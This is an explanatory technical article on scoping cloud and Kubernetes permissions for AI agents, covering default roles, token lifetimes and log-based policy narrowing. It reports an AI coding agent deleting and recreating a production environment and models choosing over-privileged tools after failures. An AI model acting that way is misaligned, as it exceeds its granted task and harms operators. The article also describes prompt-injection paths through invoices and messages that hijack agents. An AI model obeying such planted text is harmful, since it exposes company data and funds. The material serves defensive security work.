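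The credentials also had broad OAuth scopes. A scope limits which Google services a token can be used with, whatever permissions its owner has. The default scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. This data stayed protected because a program also needs a matching permission to open someone's mail or files, and Google does not grant Workspace permissions by default. Unit 42 still objected to the scopes because customers could not edit them. If an administrator later gave the service agent access to Workspace data, the scopes would not stop a hijacked agent from using it.

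Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account that has only the permissions the AI agent needs.

### A flaw in a small helper function

Two AWS security bulletins from the summer of 2026 show how much the effect of an ordinary bug depends on the permissions of the role involved. Both concern `install_packages()`, a function in the AgentCore Python SDK that an agent uses to add libraries to its Code Interpreter sandbox. The function put the library's name into a command that it sent to the sandbox, so a specially crafted name could include extra commands.

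The original check rejected names containing certain characters, but its list of characters was incomplete. AWS fixed this in version 1.6.1 and described the problem in *CVE-2026-12530* (2026). Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, then found a way around the new check. AWS responded with a second bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), and another fix in version 1.18.1. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, dates the first fix to April and the second to July, so customers who installed the first fix promptly were still exposed for about three months.

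In many agents, the language model chooses which libraries to install, and the text it reads can influence that choice. Text in a supplier's invoice might cause the document reader to install a library with a harmful name. The first bulletin advised customers who couldn't upgrade to keep user-supplied and externally influenced text away from the function. The second explicitly added model-generated input to the warning.

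Garcia's commands ran inside the sandbox, as the agent's own code would. They could obtain AWS credentials only if the customer had attached an execution role to the interpreter. The same flaw would therefore have had very different effects in the invoice system:

| Role attached to the reader's interpreter | What an attacker gains in AWS |
|---|---|
| None | No AWS credentials, only whatever is in the sandbox |
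| A role that can only write logs | The ability to add false log entries |
| The reader's own narrow role | Every invoice in the folder, and model calls at the company's expense |
| A role with broad access to AWS services | Most of the account's data |

Both flaws score 7.3 out of 10 on the CVSS 3.1 severity scale in all four rows, so a company that ranks its repairs by score alone could put off the most dangerous case. Upgrading fixes these two flaws, and a narrow role also limits the damage from future ones.

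### An outage at Amazon

An agent can also get its permissions from the person who runs it, as coding assistants often do. Amazon has confirmed a December 2025 outage caused by a misconfigured role, but disputes that its coding agent, Kiro, was to blame.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's AI tool Kiro make certain changes, according to The Decoder. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to a passage of the newspaper's text in Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

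Amazon attributes the outage to user error in configuring access controls and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It says the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a service for analyzing AWS bills, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's report of a second outage. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

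The two accounts agree that someone had more access than they should have. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineers let the agent make some changes and it decided which ones, so no person chose to delete the environment, though Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done so. A mistake in an operator's permissions matters more when an agent has all of them, because the agent can use them without the operator judging each action first. The outage also happened without an attacker or planted instructions.

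### The defaults in December 2026

AWS no longer recommends the starter toolkit for new projects, and the toolkit's *Runtime Permissions* page directs developers to the newer AgentCore CLI. The toolkit still creates a role if the developer doesn't specify one, but the policy now documented for that role doesn't grant access to other agents' memory, to code interpreters or to other agents. The template for container agents in the main AgentCore documentation also omits these permissions.

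Both policies still cover every container image in the account's region, so a hijacked agent could read other programs' code and any passwords or settings that developers left in the images. The main template also lets an agent get a token on behalf of any user whose identifier the caller supplies, with no check that the user has signed in. AWS advises customers to deny this permission in production if their application has signed tokens that identify its users.

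The newest default, the PowerUserAccess policy that role manager gives a new Lambda function, grants far more access than the toolkit role that AWS had called unfit for production. If the company built its document reader as a Lambda function and accepted the default, a hijacked reader could read every bucket, alter the ledger and fetch the mail key.

Role manager is off in most AWS accounts. In accounts that customers create through what AWS calls its new experience, it is on from the start, and they cannot turn it off until they activate advanced features. These customers are probably the least likely to know what an execution role is.

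The directory in AWS's *Overview of role templates* covers eight services, and five of them use the same broad power-user template: Lambda, CloudFormation, Elastic Beanstalk, EventBridge and Step Functions. EventBridge is surprising here because AWS's announcement used it as an example of a well-defined task, a rule that passes events to a queue. AgentCore is not in the directory, even though, according to AWS's documentation, it attaches a role by itself when role manager is on. A developer who accepts that role should read its policy.

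Agents on Google's platform still use the shared service agent by default, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. Google instead recommends giving each agent a separate identity, which starts with access to little more than logging, model calls and the agent's own data. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed per-agent identities at its re:Invent conference.

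Sharing the service agent causes a problem even if Google trims its permissions. When an agent needs more access, Google says to grant the service agent additional roles. Google Cloud's *Service agents* shows that the service agent's standard role applies to the whole project. If the invoice company gave the service agent access to the ledger for the ledger writer, the document reader would get that access too. A custom service account has the same problem if all four agents use it.

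### Whether defaults stay in development

AWS defends broad defaults by arguing that developers should be able to build first and narrow permissions later. When a role runs a customer's own code, AWS cannot know which services the code will call, and a beginner whose code was denied access might attach an administrator policy. AWS also notes that these are ordinary roles that customers can inspect and edit, and it advises customers to turn role manager off for production workloads.

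The researchers argue that many customers will never narrow the roles. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from another security company, Mitigant, argues that organizations that missed AWS's warning when they deployed are exposed in production. Excess permissions also cause no errors that would prompt a review. AWS added its warning only after Unit 42's report, so a developer who deployed an agent before then could have read the documentation carefully and still not have known about the risk.

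It is unclear how often default roles reach production. Unit 42 and Mitigant tested agents they set up themselves, so their demonstrations show what the roles allowed but not how many companies used them. Zenity, Mitigant and Unit 42's parent company also sell products that address the problem. The Kiro outage happened in production, but the excess permissions belonged to an engineer and did not come from a template.

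AWS's argument is reasonable for Lambda, where it can't predict what a customer's code will do. It is much weaker for the starter toolkit, which created the agent's memory store and image repository itself and so could have named them in the policy instead of using wildcards. The narrower templates that AWS now publishes also suggest that a basic agent never needed access to every other agent in the account. Google's recommended per-agent identity likewise starts without access to every storage bucket.

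Narrowing a default does not change the roles that customers already have. A role the toolkit created last year keeps its old policy until someone edits it, and turning off role manager leaves its existing roles unchanged. These roles are easy to find because the toolkit's execution roles have names that begin with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime-`, and each role from role manager records the template it came from.

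## Service accounts for agents in containers

The invoice company could also run its four agents as containers in its own Kubernetes cluster. It would then write the permissions itself, but it would still start from Kubernetes' defaults. Kubernetes gives every pod an identity and, unless someone turns this off, a token that proves it, even if the pod needs neither.

### How a pod gets its identity

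Programs read and change a cluster's contents by calling its API server, and a pod makes these calls under a service account. Each service account belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster, and every namespace comes with an account called `default`.

According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, if a new pod's definition doesn't name a service account, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's `default` account. It then places a token for the account in every container of the pod, as a file under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`. Code in the container sends the token with its requests to the API server, which uses it to identify the account.

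A new account can do almost nothing. Its permissions come from role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator writes a role and binds it to the account. A Kubernetes role is a list of permitted operations, unlike an IAM role, which is an identity that a program assumes. A `RoleBinding` grants the operations in one namespace, and a `ClusterRoleBinding` grants them everywhere in the cluster. RBAC has no deny rules, so an account can do everything any of its roles allows.

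### The life of a bound token

Suppose the ledger writer's pod starts at 9:00. The kubelet, the program that runs pods on each node (a machine in the cluster), requests a token from the API server and writes it into the new pod. This is called a bound token because it is tied to that pod.

The token is signed text that includes the account's name, the pod's name and unique ID, an expiry time and an audience. The audience is the system meant to accept the token, by default the API server. The API server rejects tokens made for other systems, as does any cloud service that checks the audience.

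For each request, the API server checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience, and whether the pod and the account still exist. It does not check where the request came from, so while the pod exists, a copy of its token works from any computer that can reach the API server.

According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the kubelet replaces a token once it is past 80% of its lifetime or more than 24 hours old. A one-hour token issued at 9:00 would therefore be replaced at 9:48. The program has to reload the token file to get the new token, and rereading it every five minutes or so is often enough. The old token keeps working until it expires.

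Kubernetes has no command for cancelling a single bound token. An administrator who suspects theft can delete the pod the token is bound to, and the API server will stop accepting the token at most 60 seconds after the pod's scheduled deletion time. Outside services that check only the token's signature and expiry time, and don't check with the API server, will keep accepting it until it expires.

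The documented default token lifetime is one hour, but the token that Kubernetes automatically places in a pod often lasts much longer. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* lists a setting, on by default, that extends these tokens to as much as a year. The sample token in the Kubernetes documentation expires 365 days after issue, and its one-hour mark (3,607 seconds) is only the time after which to warn.

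The extension exists because older client libraries read the token once and never reload it, so a strict one-hour limit would break them. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, accepts the tokens for up to 90 days, according to AWS, and marks each use after the first hour in its audit log. In one of its configuration checks, the security company Tenable recommends turning the extension off because it overrides any maximum lifetime the administrator has set. The extension hardly matters for an agent whose pod exists for five minutes, because deleting the pod invalidates the token. But if the ledger writer runs for months in one pod, a token stolen on the first day could work for months.

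Even so, bound tokens are a large improvement on what came before:

| | Bound token | Older token |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | A file in the pod | A Secret, the Kubernetes object for confidential data |
| Expiry | One hour by default, up to a year with the extension | Never |
| Renewal | The kubelet replaces it | None |
| After the pod is gone | The API server refuses it | It still works |
| How to cancel it | Delete the pod | Delete the Secret |

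Before version 1.22, Kubernetes automatically put the older kind of service account token into pods, and anyone with the right permissions can still create one by hand. Since version 1.29, Kubernetes invalidates automatically generated tokens that nobody has used for a year and deletes them after another year without use. It doesn't clean up manually created tokens, so a company with an old cluster has to look for those itself.

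### Exchanging the token for cloud permissions

The ledger is a database table in AWS, outside the cluster. Kubernetes roles cannot grant access to it, so the pod also needs cloud credentials. Administrators used to store a permanent cloud key in the cluster for this. The three large cloud providers now let a pod use its service account to obtain short-lived credentials.

On EKS, AWS recommends a feature called Pod Identity. An administrator associates the service account with an IAM role, and AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes the rest:

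1. When the pod starts, EKS adds a second token, with the audience `pods.eks.amazonaws.com` and a lifetime of 24 hours. It also sets environment variables that contain the token's location and a local network address.
2. A helper program on the node obtains temporary credentials for the role from AWS.
3. The AWS library in the container uses the environment variables to fetch those credentials from the helper, and signs its requests with them.

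The library looks for credentials in several places and uses the first ones it finds. If someone left an old access key in a place it searches before the association's credentials, the pod will keep using that key, without any error, even after the administrator sets up the association.

On Google's managed service, GKE, the pod doesn't need a token file. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains that a metadata server on the node intercepts the pod's request for cloud credentials, gets a token for the pod's account from the API server, and exchanges it for a Google access token. On Azure, the pod makes the exchange itself. According to Microsoft, Azure's Kubernetes service adds a token to pods with a certain label, and the client library sends it to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Entra ID verifies the signature with the cluster's public keys and returns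 its own token.

| | EKS Pod Identity | GKE | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the exchange | A helper on the node | A metadata server on the node | The library in the container |
| Kubernetes token lasts | 24 hours | The metadata server requests it as needed | 1 hour by default, up to 24 |
| Cloud credentials last | Up to several hours | 1 hour by default | 24 hours |

Deleting a hijacked pod doesn't cancel cloud credentials it has already obtained. On Azure, an attacker who copied an Entra token could use it for the rest of its 24-hour lifetime. An attacker could also keep exchanging a stolen Kubernetes token for Entra tokens until the Kubernetes token expires, because checking it against public keys doesn't show whether the pod still exists.

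A service account can therefore use both its cluster permissions and the permissions of its cloud role. Someone who reviewed only the ledger writer's Kubernetes permissions would see almost no access, although its IAM role can write to the company's books.

On GKE, Google identifies a service account by its project, namespace and name, regardless of cluster. If a developer sets up a test cluster in the same project and reuses the production names, pods in the test cluster get the production ledger writer's access. Google recommends separate projects, distinct namespace names, or policy conditions that restrict access to particular clusters.

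### An account for the ledger writer

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* contains most of the rules for scoping an account, and they suit agents well:

- **Give each agent its own account.** Pods that share an account share every permission that any one of them needs.
- **Don't use `default`.** It starts with almost no permissions, but if someone grants it access for the sake of one pod, every pod in the namespace without a named account gets that access too.
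- **Leave out the token if the agent never calls the cluster API.** A hijacked agent can't steal a token that isn't there, and a role that someone binds to the account later won't give the agent anything it can use.
- **Bind roles in one namespace** and avoid cluster-wide bindings, so that a mistake stays within that namespace.
- **Avoid wildcards.** In Kubernetes a star also covers types of object that don't exist yet, and installing an add-on can create new ones.

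By these rules the ledger writer needs no Kubernetes role, because adding rows to an AWS table doesn't involve the cluster API. But suppose the company runs two copies, so that it can still record invoices when one fails. To keep both from entering the same invoice, the copies share a Lease, a small Kubernetes object that programs can use as a lock. This is the account with its role:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
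kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: ledger-writer
  namespace: invoice-ledger
automountServiceAccountToken: false
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: ledger-lock
  namespace: invoice-ledger
rules:
- apiGroups: ["coordination.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["leases"]
  resourceNames: ["ledger-lock"]
  verbs: ["get", "update"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
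kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: ledger-lock
  namespace: invoice-ledger
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: ledger-writer
  namespace: invoice-ledger
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: ledger-lock
```

The role allows two operations on one named Lease, which serves as the lock. RBAC can't restrict creation to a particular name, so the role doesn't allow creating Leases, and an administrator creates this one in advance.

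The `automountServiceAccountToken: false` line stops Kubernetes from placing a token in every container. The ledger writer's pod has two containers: `agent`, where the language model chooses what to do, and `ledger-tool`, an ordinary program that writes the rows. Only the second one needs the lock, so the pod's definition gives the token to that container alone:

```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: ledger-writer
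  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example.com/ledger-agent:1.4
  - name: ledger-tool
    image: registry.example.com/ledger-tool:2.0
    volumeMounts:
    - name: cluster-token
      mountPath: /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: cluster-token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
          expirationSeconds: 3600
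      - configMap:
          name: kube-root-ca.crt
          items:
          - key: ca.crt
            path: ca.crt
```

A token requested this way also expires after an hour, because the one-year extension applies only to tokens that Kubernetes adds by itself. The second source in the volume is a certificate that lets the program confirm it is talking to the real API server.

The last step is to associate the account with an IAM role. Turning off the automatic token doesn't interfere with this, because EKS adds the token for AWS separately.

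### Permissions that give more than they appear to

Some Kubernetes permissions look minor and amount to control of a namespace or even the cluster. Kubernetes lists these among others:

| Permission | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| `list` or `watch` on Secrets | Read their contents, just as with `get` |
| `create` on pods | Mount any Secret in the namespace and run as any of its service accounts |
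| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issue tokens for existing accounts |
| `bind` on roles | Attach a role with permissions the holder doesn't have |
| `escalate` on roles | Write a role with permissions the holder doesn't have |
| `impersonate` | Act as another user |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every pod on a node, without an audit log entry |
| `create` on persistent volumes | Get at the files of the node itself |

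The `nodes/proxy` permission is the easiest of these to misjudge, because a role that allows only `get` looks read-only.

Permission to create pods is the one most likely to come up in an agent system. The orchestrator's job is to start the other three agents, and the obvious way to do that in Kubernetes is to let it create their pods. But a hijacked orchestrator could then create a pod that runs as `ledger-writer`, with that account's cluster permissions and the ledger's IAM role. Kubernetes has no second check like the one on AWS, where a program that creates a function also needs `iam:PassRole` for the role it assigns to that function.

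The company has two reasonable alternatives. It can keep the three agents running and let the orchestrator send them work over the network, which requires no Kubernetes permissions. Or it can have an ordinary program create the pods from fixed templates, and let the orchestrator only choose a template and supply an invoice number.

For the same reason, Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to put resources that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces. The ledger writer above has its own namespace, so someone who can deploy the document reader can't automatically run as the ledger writer.

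### What the containers in one pod share

Each container in a pod normally has its own files and processes, so code in `agent` can't read the cluster token mounted in `ledger-tool`. But the containers share a service account and a network address, and they can call each other over the loopback interface, which carries traffic within a machine.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform built around this separation. Agyn starts a pod for each conversation with an agent. The pod's main container runs the agent, and each tool server (a program that offers tools to the agent through MCP) runs in its own container. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never to the main container. Agyn also issues every agent a short-lived certificate to identify it on the network.

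This arrangement would suit the mail sender, whose API key would go to the mail tool's container. An attacker who took over the agent through text in a supplier's message could make it print all its environment variables and search all its files without finding the key. A flaw in one tool server wouldn't expose another's key either. By contrast, Benkovich and Valkov report that kagent, another open-source platform, puts the credentials for its language model in the pod's environment variables.

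An attacker who controls the agent doesn't necessarily need the key, though. The agent is allowed to call the mail tool, so the attacker can make the agent email an invoice to a stranger, and the tool will use the key to send it. Separate containers don't block such requests, so the tool servers have to check them in ordinary code, for example by sending mail only to the address the company has on file for that supplier.

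The separation itself also has gaps. A tool server that includes its key in an error message exposes the key to the agent. The containers share a loopback interface, so a compromised tool server could call the others unless they authenticate callers. Agyn stops an idle pod after five minutes by default but keeps its workspace for the next one, so a malicious file in the workspace can outlast the pod.

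Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, conclude that even a compromised language model can't leak credentials or reach services it isn't authorized to use. The claim about credentials is plausible as long as no tool reveals its secret. Their evaluation compares features across five platforms, of which only Agyn has every feature listed, but it doesn't include any attacks. They also list unfinished work, including narrower network rules and a hard limit on spending, so a hijacked agent could presumably still run up a large bill.

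Separate containers in a pod can still share a cloud role. EKS Pod Identity gives the pod's containers access to the role, so the `agent` container in the ledger writer's pod can also obtain the credentials for writing to the ledger. An attacker who can run code in that container could bypass the tool server and its checks. Azure also adds its token to every container by default, but an annotation on the pod can exclude some of them.

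On AWS, the company could move `ledger-tool` to a separate pod with its own service account. The agent's IAM role would then cover only model calls and logs, and the tool's role would cover only the ledger table. The tool would have to verify which pod is calling it, because it would be reachable over the cluster's network.

### Exposure on the node

Pods on the same node share its operating system kernel. If a process escapes its container because of a kernel flaw or excessive privileges, service accounts no longer separate it from the other pods on that node. AWS (2025) states in its Pod Identity documentation, "Containers are not a security boundary".

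AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* warns that such a process may be able to read the tokens of other pods on the node and use them to get those pods' cloud credentials. Storage drivers and network plugins often have broad permissions, and they run in a DaemonSet, which places a copy of a pod on every node. AWS advises treating the permissions of their service accounts, in the cluster and in AWS, as accessible from every node.

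Unless the company blocks pods from calling the node's metadata endpoint, any container can fetch the credentials of the node's IAM role without escaping. According to AWS, the container may then also be able to get the credentials of other pods on the node. On GKE, the metadata server intercepts calls to the endpoint, except from pods that use the node's own network.

The document reader is the agent most exposed to strangers, and the ledger writer is the one whose credentials matter most. Kubernetes recommends keeping pods with powerful permissions away from untrusted or publicly exposed ones, so the company should schedule these two on different nodes. It can also enforce the strictest of the built-in Pod Security Standards, called `restricted`, in the agents' namespaces, which makes escape less likely by refusing pods that ask for dangerous privileges. Neither measure removes the DaemonSet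 pods from the reader's node. To see what one of their accounts can do, an administrator can run this command, with the names filled in:

```
kubectl auth can-i --list --as=system:serviceaccount:NAMESPACE:SERVICE_ACCOUNT
```

The command covers only the Kubernetes permissions, so the administrator has to look up the cloud role separately.

### Managing hundreds of accounts

Four service accounts are easy to manage. If the company had sixty subsidiaries, each with its own ledger and four agents, it would need 240, most of them with a cloud role. Keeping a test copy of everything would double that number.

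The platforms' limits differ widely, and some of them push companies towards sharing:

| Platform | Limit |
|---|---|
| EKS Pod Identity | 5,000 associations per cluster |
| IAM roles for service accounts, AWS's older method | Typically 4 service accounts per role, 8 at most |
| GKE | Above 3,000 service accounts in a cluster, the metadata server may run out of memory and stop |
| Azure | 20 federated credentials per managed identity |

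A managed identity is Azure's counterpart to an IAM role for software. Under the original scheme, each service account that uses a managed identity takes up one of the 20 federated credentials that identity is allowed, and Microsoft acknowledges that this limit often forced teams to create duplicate identities. Microsoft says its newer identity bindings need only one federated credential per managed identity, however many clusters use it. This makes it easier for sixty copies of the same program to share an identity, but it doesn't help if each copy should reach a different ledger.

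AWS customers can also run into the quota of 5,000 IAM roles per account. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes a way to use fewer roles. The company could write one role that covers all sixty ledgers, then attach a session policy to each association to limit its access to one ledger. The policy can have at most 2,048 characters, and changes take up to ten seconds to apply. An association with a session policy also can't use session tags, the labels that Pod Identity otherwise adds to credentials. A single role can use these tags to give each service account different access.

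Mistakes are more dangerous with the shared role than with separate roles. The session policy is optional, so if someone forgets it when adding the sixty-first subsidiary, that subsidiary's ledger writer can write to every ledger in the group and will still work normally in testing. With separate roles, a forgotten permission causes an error that somebody notices.

The number of accounts a company needs also depends on what it counts as one agent. Teleport's *Kubernetes for Agentic AI* repeats advice from an industry group, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, to give each running instance of an agent a unique identity. Teleport sells identity software, but it is right that investigators need to know which agent did what. If the company started a new pod for every invoice, though, giving each pod its own service account would create thousands of accounts with identical permissions. Within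 the cluster, copies of an agent can share an account because each bound token includes its pod's name and unique ID, which let the API server tell the copies apart.

Most companies at this scale generate accounts, roles and bindings from a template. Agyn similarly defines agents and their secrets in files that colleagues can review before a change takes effect. A template saves much work, but a wildcard (`*`) in it gives all 240 accounts the same excess permission.

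Templates also make it easy to create accounts and forget to remove them completely. A role binding refers to an account by name. If the company closes a subsidiary and deletes its accounts but not the bindings, anyone who can create an account with the old name in that namespace can get its permissions. Google's cloud policies can instead refer to an account by its unique ID, which a new account with the old name would not match.

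## Deriving permissions from logs and removing what is unused

Narrowing a wildcard permission by hand in 240 accounts is slow, because someone has to work out what each agent needs. AWS and Google offer tools that propose narrower permissions based on an identity's past calls. But past calls predict an agent's needs less reliably than they predict an ordinary program's.

### From a log to a proposed policy

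AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes how to generate a policy with its IAM Access Analyzer tool. An administrator chooses a role and a period of up to 90 days. The tool reads the role's calls in CloudTrail and lists the actions it finds. For some services, it detects only that the role used the service, so the administrator has to fill in the actions. The result is a policy template with placeholders for the resource names.

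The template would leave out the document reader's most important permission. CloudTrail distinguishes management events, such as creating a bucket, from data events, such as fetching a file from it. It records data events only if the customer turns them on, and even then Access Analyzer doesn't convert them into actions. Fetching an invoice and adding a row to the ledger are both data events. In *Unable to generate policy with access analyzer*, a post on AWS's forum, a user describes creating a database table, writing an item to it and downloading a file. The user had turned on data events, but only the table's creation appeared in the log, and the generated policy was empty.

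The template also omits `iam:PassRole`, which CloudTrail doesn't record, so a deployment program that switched to the generated policy could no longer assign roles to functions. But the tool reviews denied calls as well as successful ones, so it might propose a permission for a request that IAM refused.

### Google's role recommendations

Google compares the permissions in an account's role with those the account used in the last 90 days, then suggests removing the role or replacing it with a narrower one. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* gives the example of a service account with the Editor role, which contains more than 3,000 permissions. The account had used fewer than ten of them, and Google suggested a role that only lets it manage stored files.

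Unlike AWS, Google also uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account will need. If many customers who use permissions A and B also use C, Google may recommend keeping C for an account that has used only A and B. This makes a recommendation less likely to break a rare task, but it can preserve a permission nobody needs. Google doesn't apply recommendations automatically and says it can't guarantee that they will never cut off access someone needs.

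The tool covers agents poorly. It ignores Kubernetes permissions and doesn't analyze grants that have conditions. For service agents, it recommends replacing only the three broadest roles (Owner, Editor and Viewer). The service agent that AI agents share by default has a different role, so the tool won't suggest narrowing it. Hemrajani writes in *What's new in IAM* that Google's policy, monitoring and governance tools now fully support its per-agent identities, but the documentation for role recommendations doesn't list those identities as covered.

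### Permissions that the log misses

Suppose a supplier occasionally withdraws an invoice, and the ledger writer then needs permission to change an existing row. If it needs the permission on a fraction *q* of days, independently, the probability that an *n*-day log contains no use of it is:

> (1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 1-in-60 chance of needing a permission each day, the chance that it never uses the permission in the 90 days the log covers is (59/60)⁹⁰, or about 22%. Even if the log recorded every call, the tool would be that likely to propose removing a permission the agent needs.

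| How often the agent needs the permission | Chance that a 30-day log misses it | Chance that a 90-day log misses it |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 7 | 1% | Almost zero |
| One day in 30 | 36% | 5% |
| One day in 60 | 60% | 22% |
| One day in 365 | 92% | 78% |

If an agent has five such permissions, each needed independently on one day in 60, it has a 71% chance of losing at least one. Reducing the risk for a single permission to 5% would take about 179 days of records, twice what either tool uses. Some tasks also follow the calendar, which breaks the assumption of independence. For example, a log from February to April will miss the year-end closing.

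In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested how much log data is enough to narrow a policy. Their program restricts each part of an existing policy as far as the logged calls allow. For example, if a role only fetched files, the program narrows its permission from all actions beginning with `s3:Get` to just `s3:GetObject`. They ran it at AWS on 11 roles volunteered by colleagues, with three months of logs for each, and it removed 76% of the allowed actions on average.

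They then gave the program only the beginning of each log and checked the resulting policy against the whole log. The first half was enough for all 11 roles. One role's policy, when built from only the first tenth, would have refused 38% of the requests. Where the program needed more of the log, the role had created resources early and deleted them or moved their data later.

These results are reassuring for ordinary software, but the test could not detect a needed permission that nobody used in those three months.

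### Calls the agent should never have made

D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the logs contain no malicious requests, which they consider reasonable because developers often run an application privately before opening it to users. But once the document reader is live, strangers influence its log. If the reader still has a wildcard policy, text hidden in an invoice could make it list all the company's buckets. Listing buckets is a management event, so the generated policy would include permission to list them.

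An agent can also make calls with more privilege than it needs when no attacker is involved. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, especially after a temporary failure. If the ledger writer's usual tool timed out and it turned to an administrator's tool, the log would record the use of administrator permissions, but not that waiting a minute and trying again would have worked.

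### Why agents make both errors worse

An agent can make different calls when it repeats a task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average score was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 when requests were deliberately vague. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more consistent.

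Much of the variation was harmless, such as different wording in a search. But an argument often determines which file or table a call reaches, so a log is probably a better guide to which actions an agent needs than to which resources it needs. A log should also be more useful for the document reader than for a finance assistant that answers open-ended questions.

The models also differed in how many different tool sequences they used per task, with Llama 3.3 70B averaging 3.3 and the others between 1.6 and 2.2. A log made with one model may therefore be a poor guide to what its successor will use. If the company replaced the ledger writer's model 20 days ago and counts only the days since, the chance of missing the permission it uses one day in 60 rises from 22% to 71%. Rewriting the prompt or adding a tool can also make the older records unreliable.

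### Reading the code instead

Another way to find out which permissions a program needs is to read its code, which includes the steps it rarely takes. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS tool that finds every call to AWS in the source code and looks up the permissions it requires. It also adds permissions for calls that one service makes to another on the program's behalf. For example, uploading a file to an encrypted bucket can require permission to use the encryption key.

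The generated policies were sufficient for nine of ten test applications. They allowed about 60% fewer permissions than policies written by an expert developer. However, they use wildcards for resource names, which someone still has to narrow.

This approach suits agents whose tools are ordinary programs. The model selects which tool to call and when, but the code of each tool is fixed, so the policy covers any sequence of calls. It doesn't help with an agent that writes its own scripts or runs shell commands, because the code doesn't exist until the agent is running.

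### How many permissions go unused

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts, has the best independent figures for cloud functions. It compares the policies of 789 open-source Lambda applications with what their code required. Excess permissions were present in 47.7% of the applications, and the median application had nine permissions but needed one. Nearly 89% used a single policy for all their functions. The code came from public repositories, so companies' production systems may differ.

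Other estimates of excess permissions are higher. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure comes from Microsoft, which at the time sold a product for finding and removing excess permissions. The paper also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that automatically build and test software), 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1% is the share of permissions used, while the 47.7% and 99.8% are the shares of programs with at least some excess.

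No published study appears to have measured how many of the cloud permissions granted to deployed AI agents they actually use. The nearest figure is from *SkillScope* (2026), which examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It confirmed that 6,590, about one in ten, took actions beyond what the user's task required. To measure agents, researchers would also need to agree on what counts as success. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that they should measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks.

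### How permissions build up

Many excess permissions begin as a quick fix. When a program fails with an access-denied error, an administrator can find the one missing permission or grant a broad set that includes it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) looked at cases from online forums and mailing lists and found that 38.1% ended with a fix that granted too much. Once the error is gone, nothing prompts anyone to withdraw the extra access. Filieri and colleagues write that developers who attach an administrator policy to get started often put off narrowing it indefinitely. Agents give administrators more access-denied errors, because an agent may keep trying calls that nobody planned for.

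A role can also gain permissions without anyone in the company changing it. AWS maintains a policy for its support service, and in December 2021 it accidentally added permission to read stored files, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta. Wildcards also cover new actions as soon as AWS introduces them, and Filieri and colleagues count 1,760 new API operations in 2025.

### Removing permissions without breaking the agent

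AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter. If the company automatically removed whatever an agent hadn't used that quarter, a permission needed on average one day in 60 would have a 63% chance of being removed within a year. So someone who knows the agent's job should review the unused permissions before the company removes them, and the company should keep more than 90 days of usage records.

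Temporary grants avoid some of this work. If an agent needs extra access to clear an error, an administrator can grant it for a week and let it expire. No one then has to remember to remove the permission, and anyone who wants to keep it has to justify it. However, a rare task may fail again two months later because the permission has expired.

Before narrowing a role, the company should test the new policy. Yeboah-Duako and Datta deployed applications with their original and reduced policies, ran the same inputs through both, and compared the results. The reduced policies broke one function, because the analysis had missed a call in a third-party library. They could not test many of the functions on AWS itself because of deployment problems. They also attempted calls that the new policies should block, and all of them were refused.

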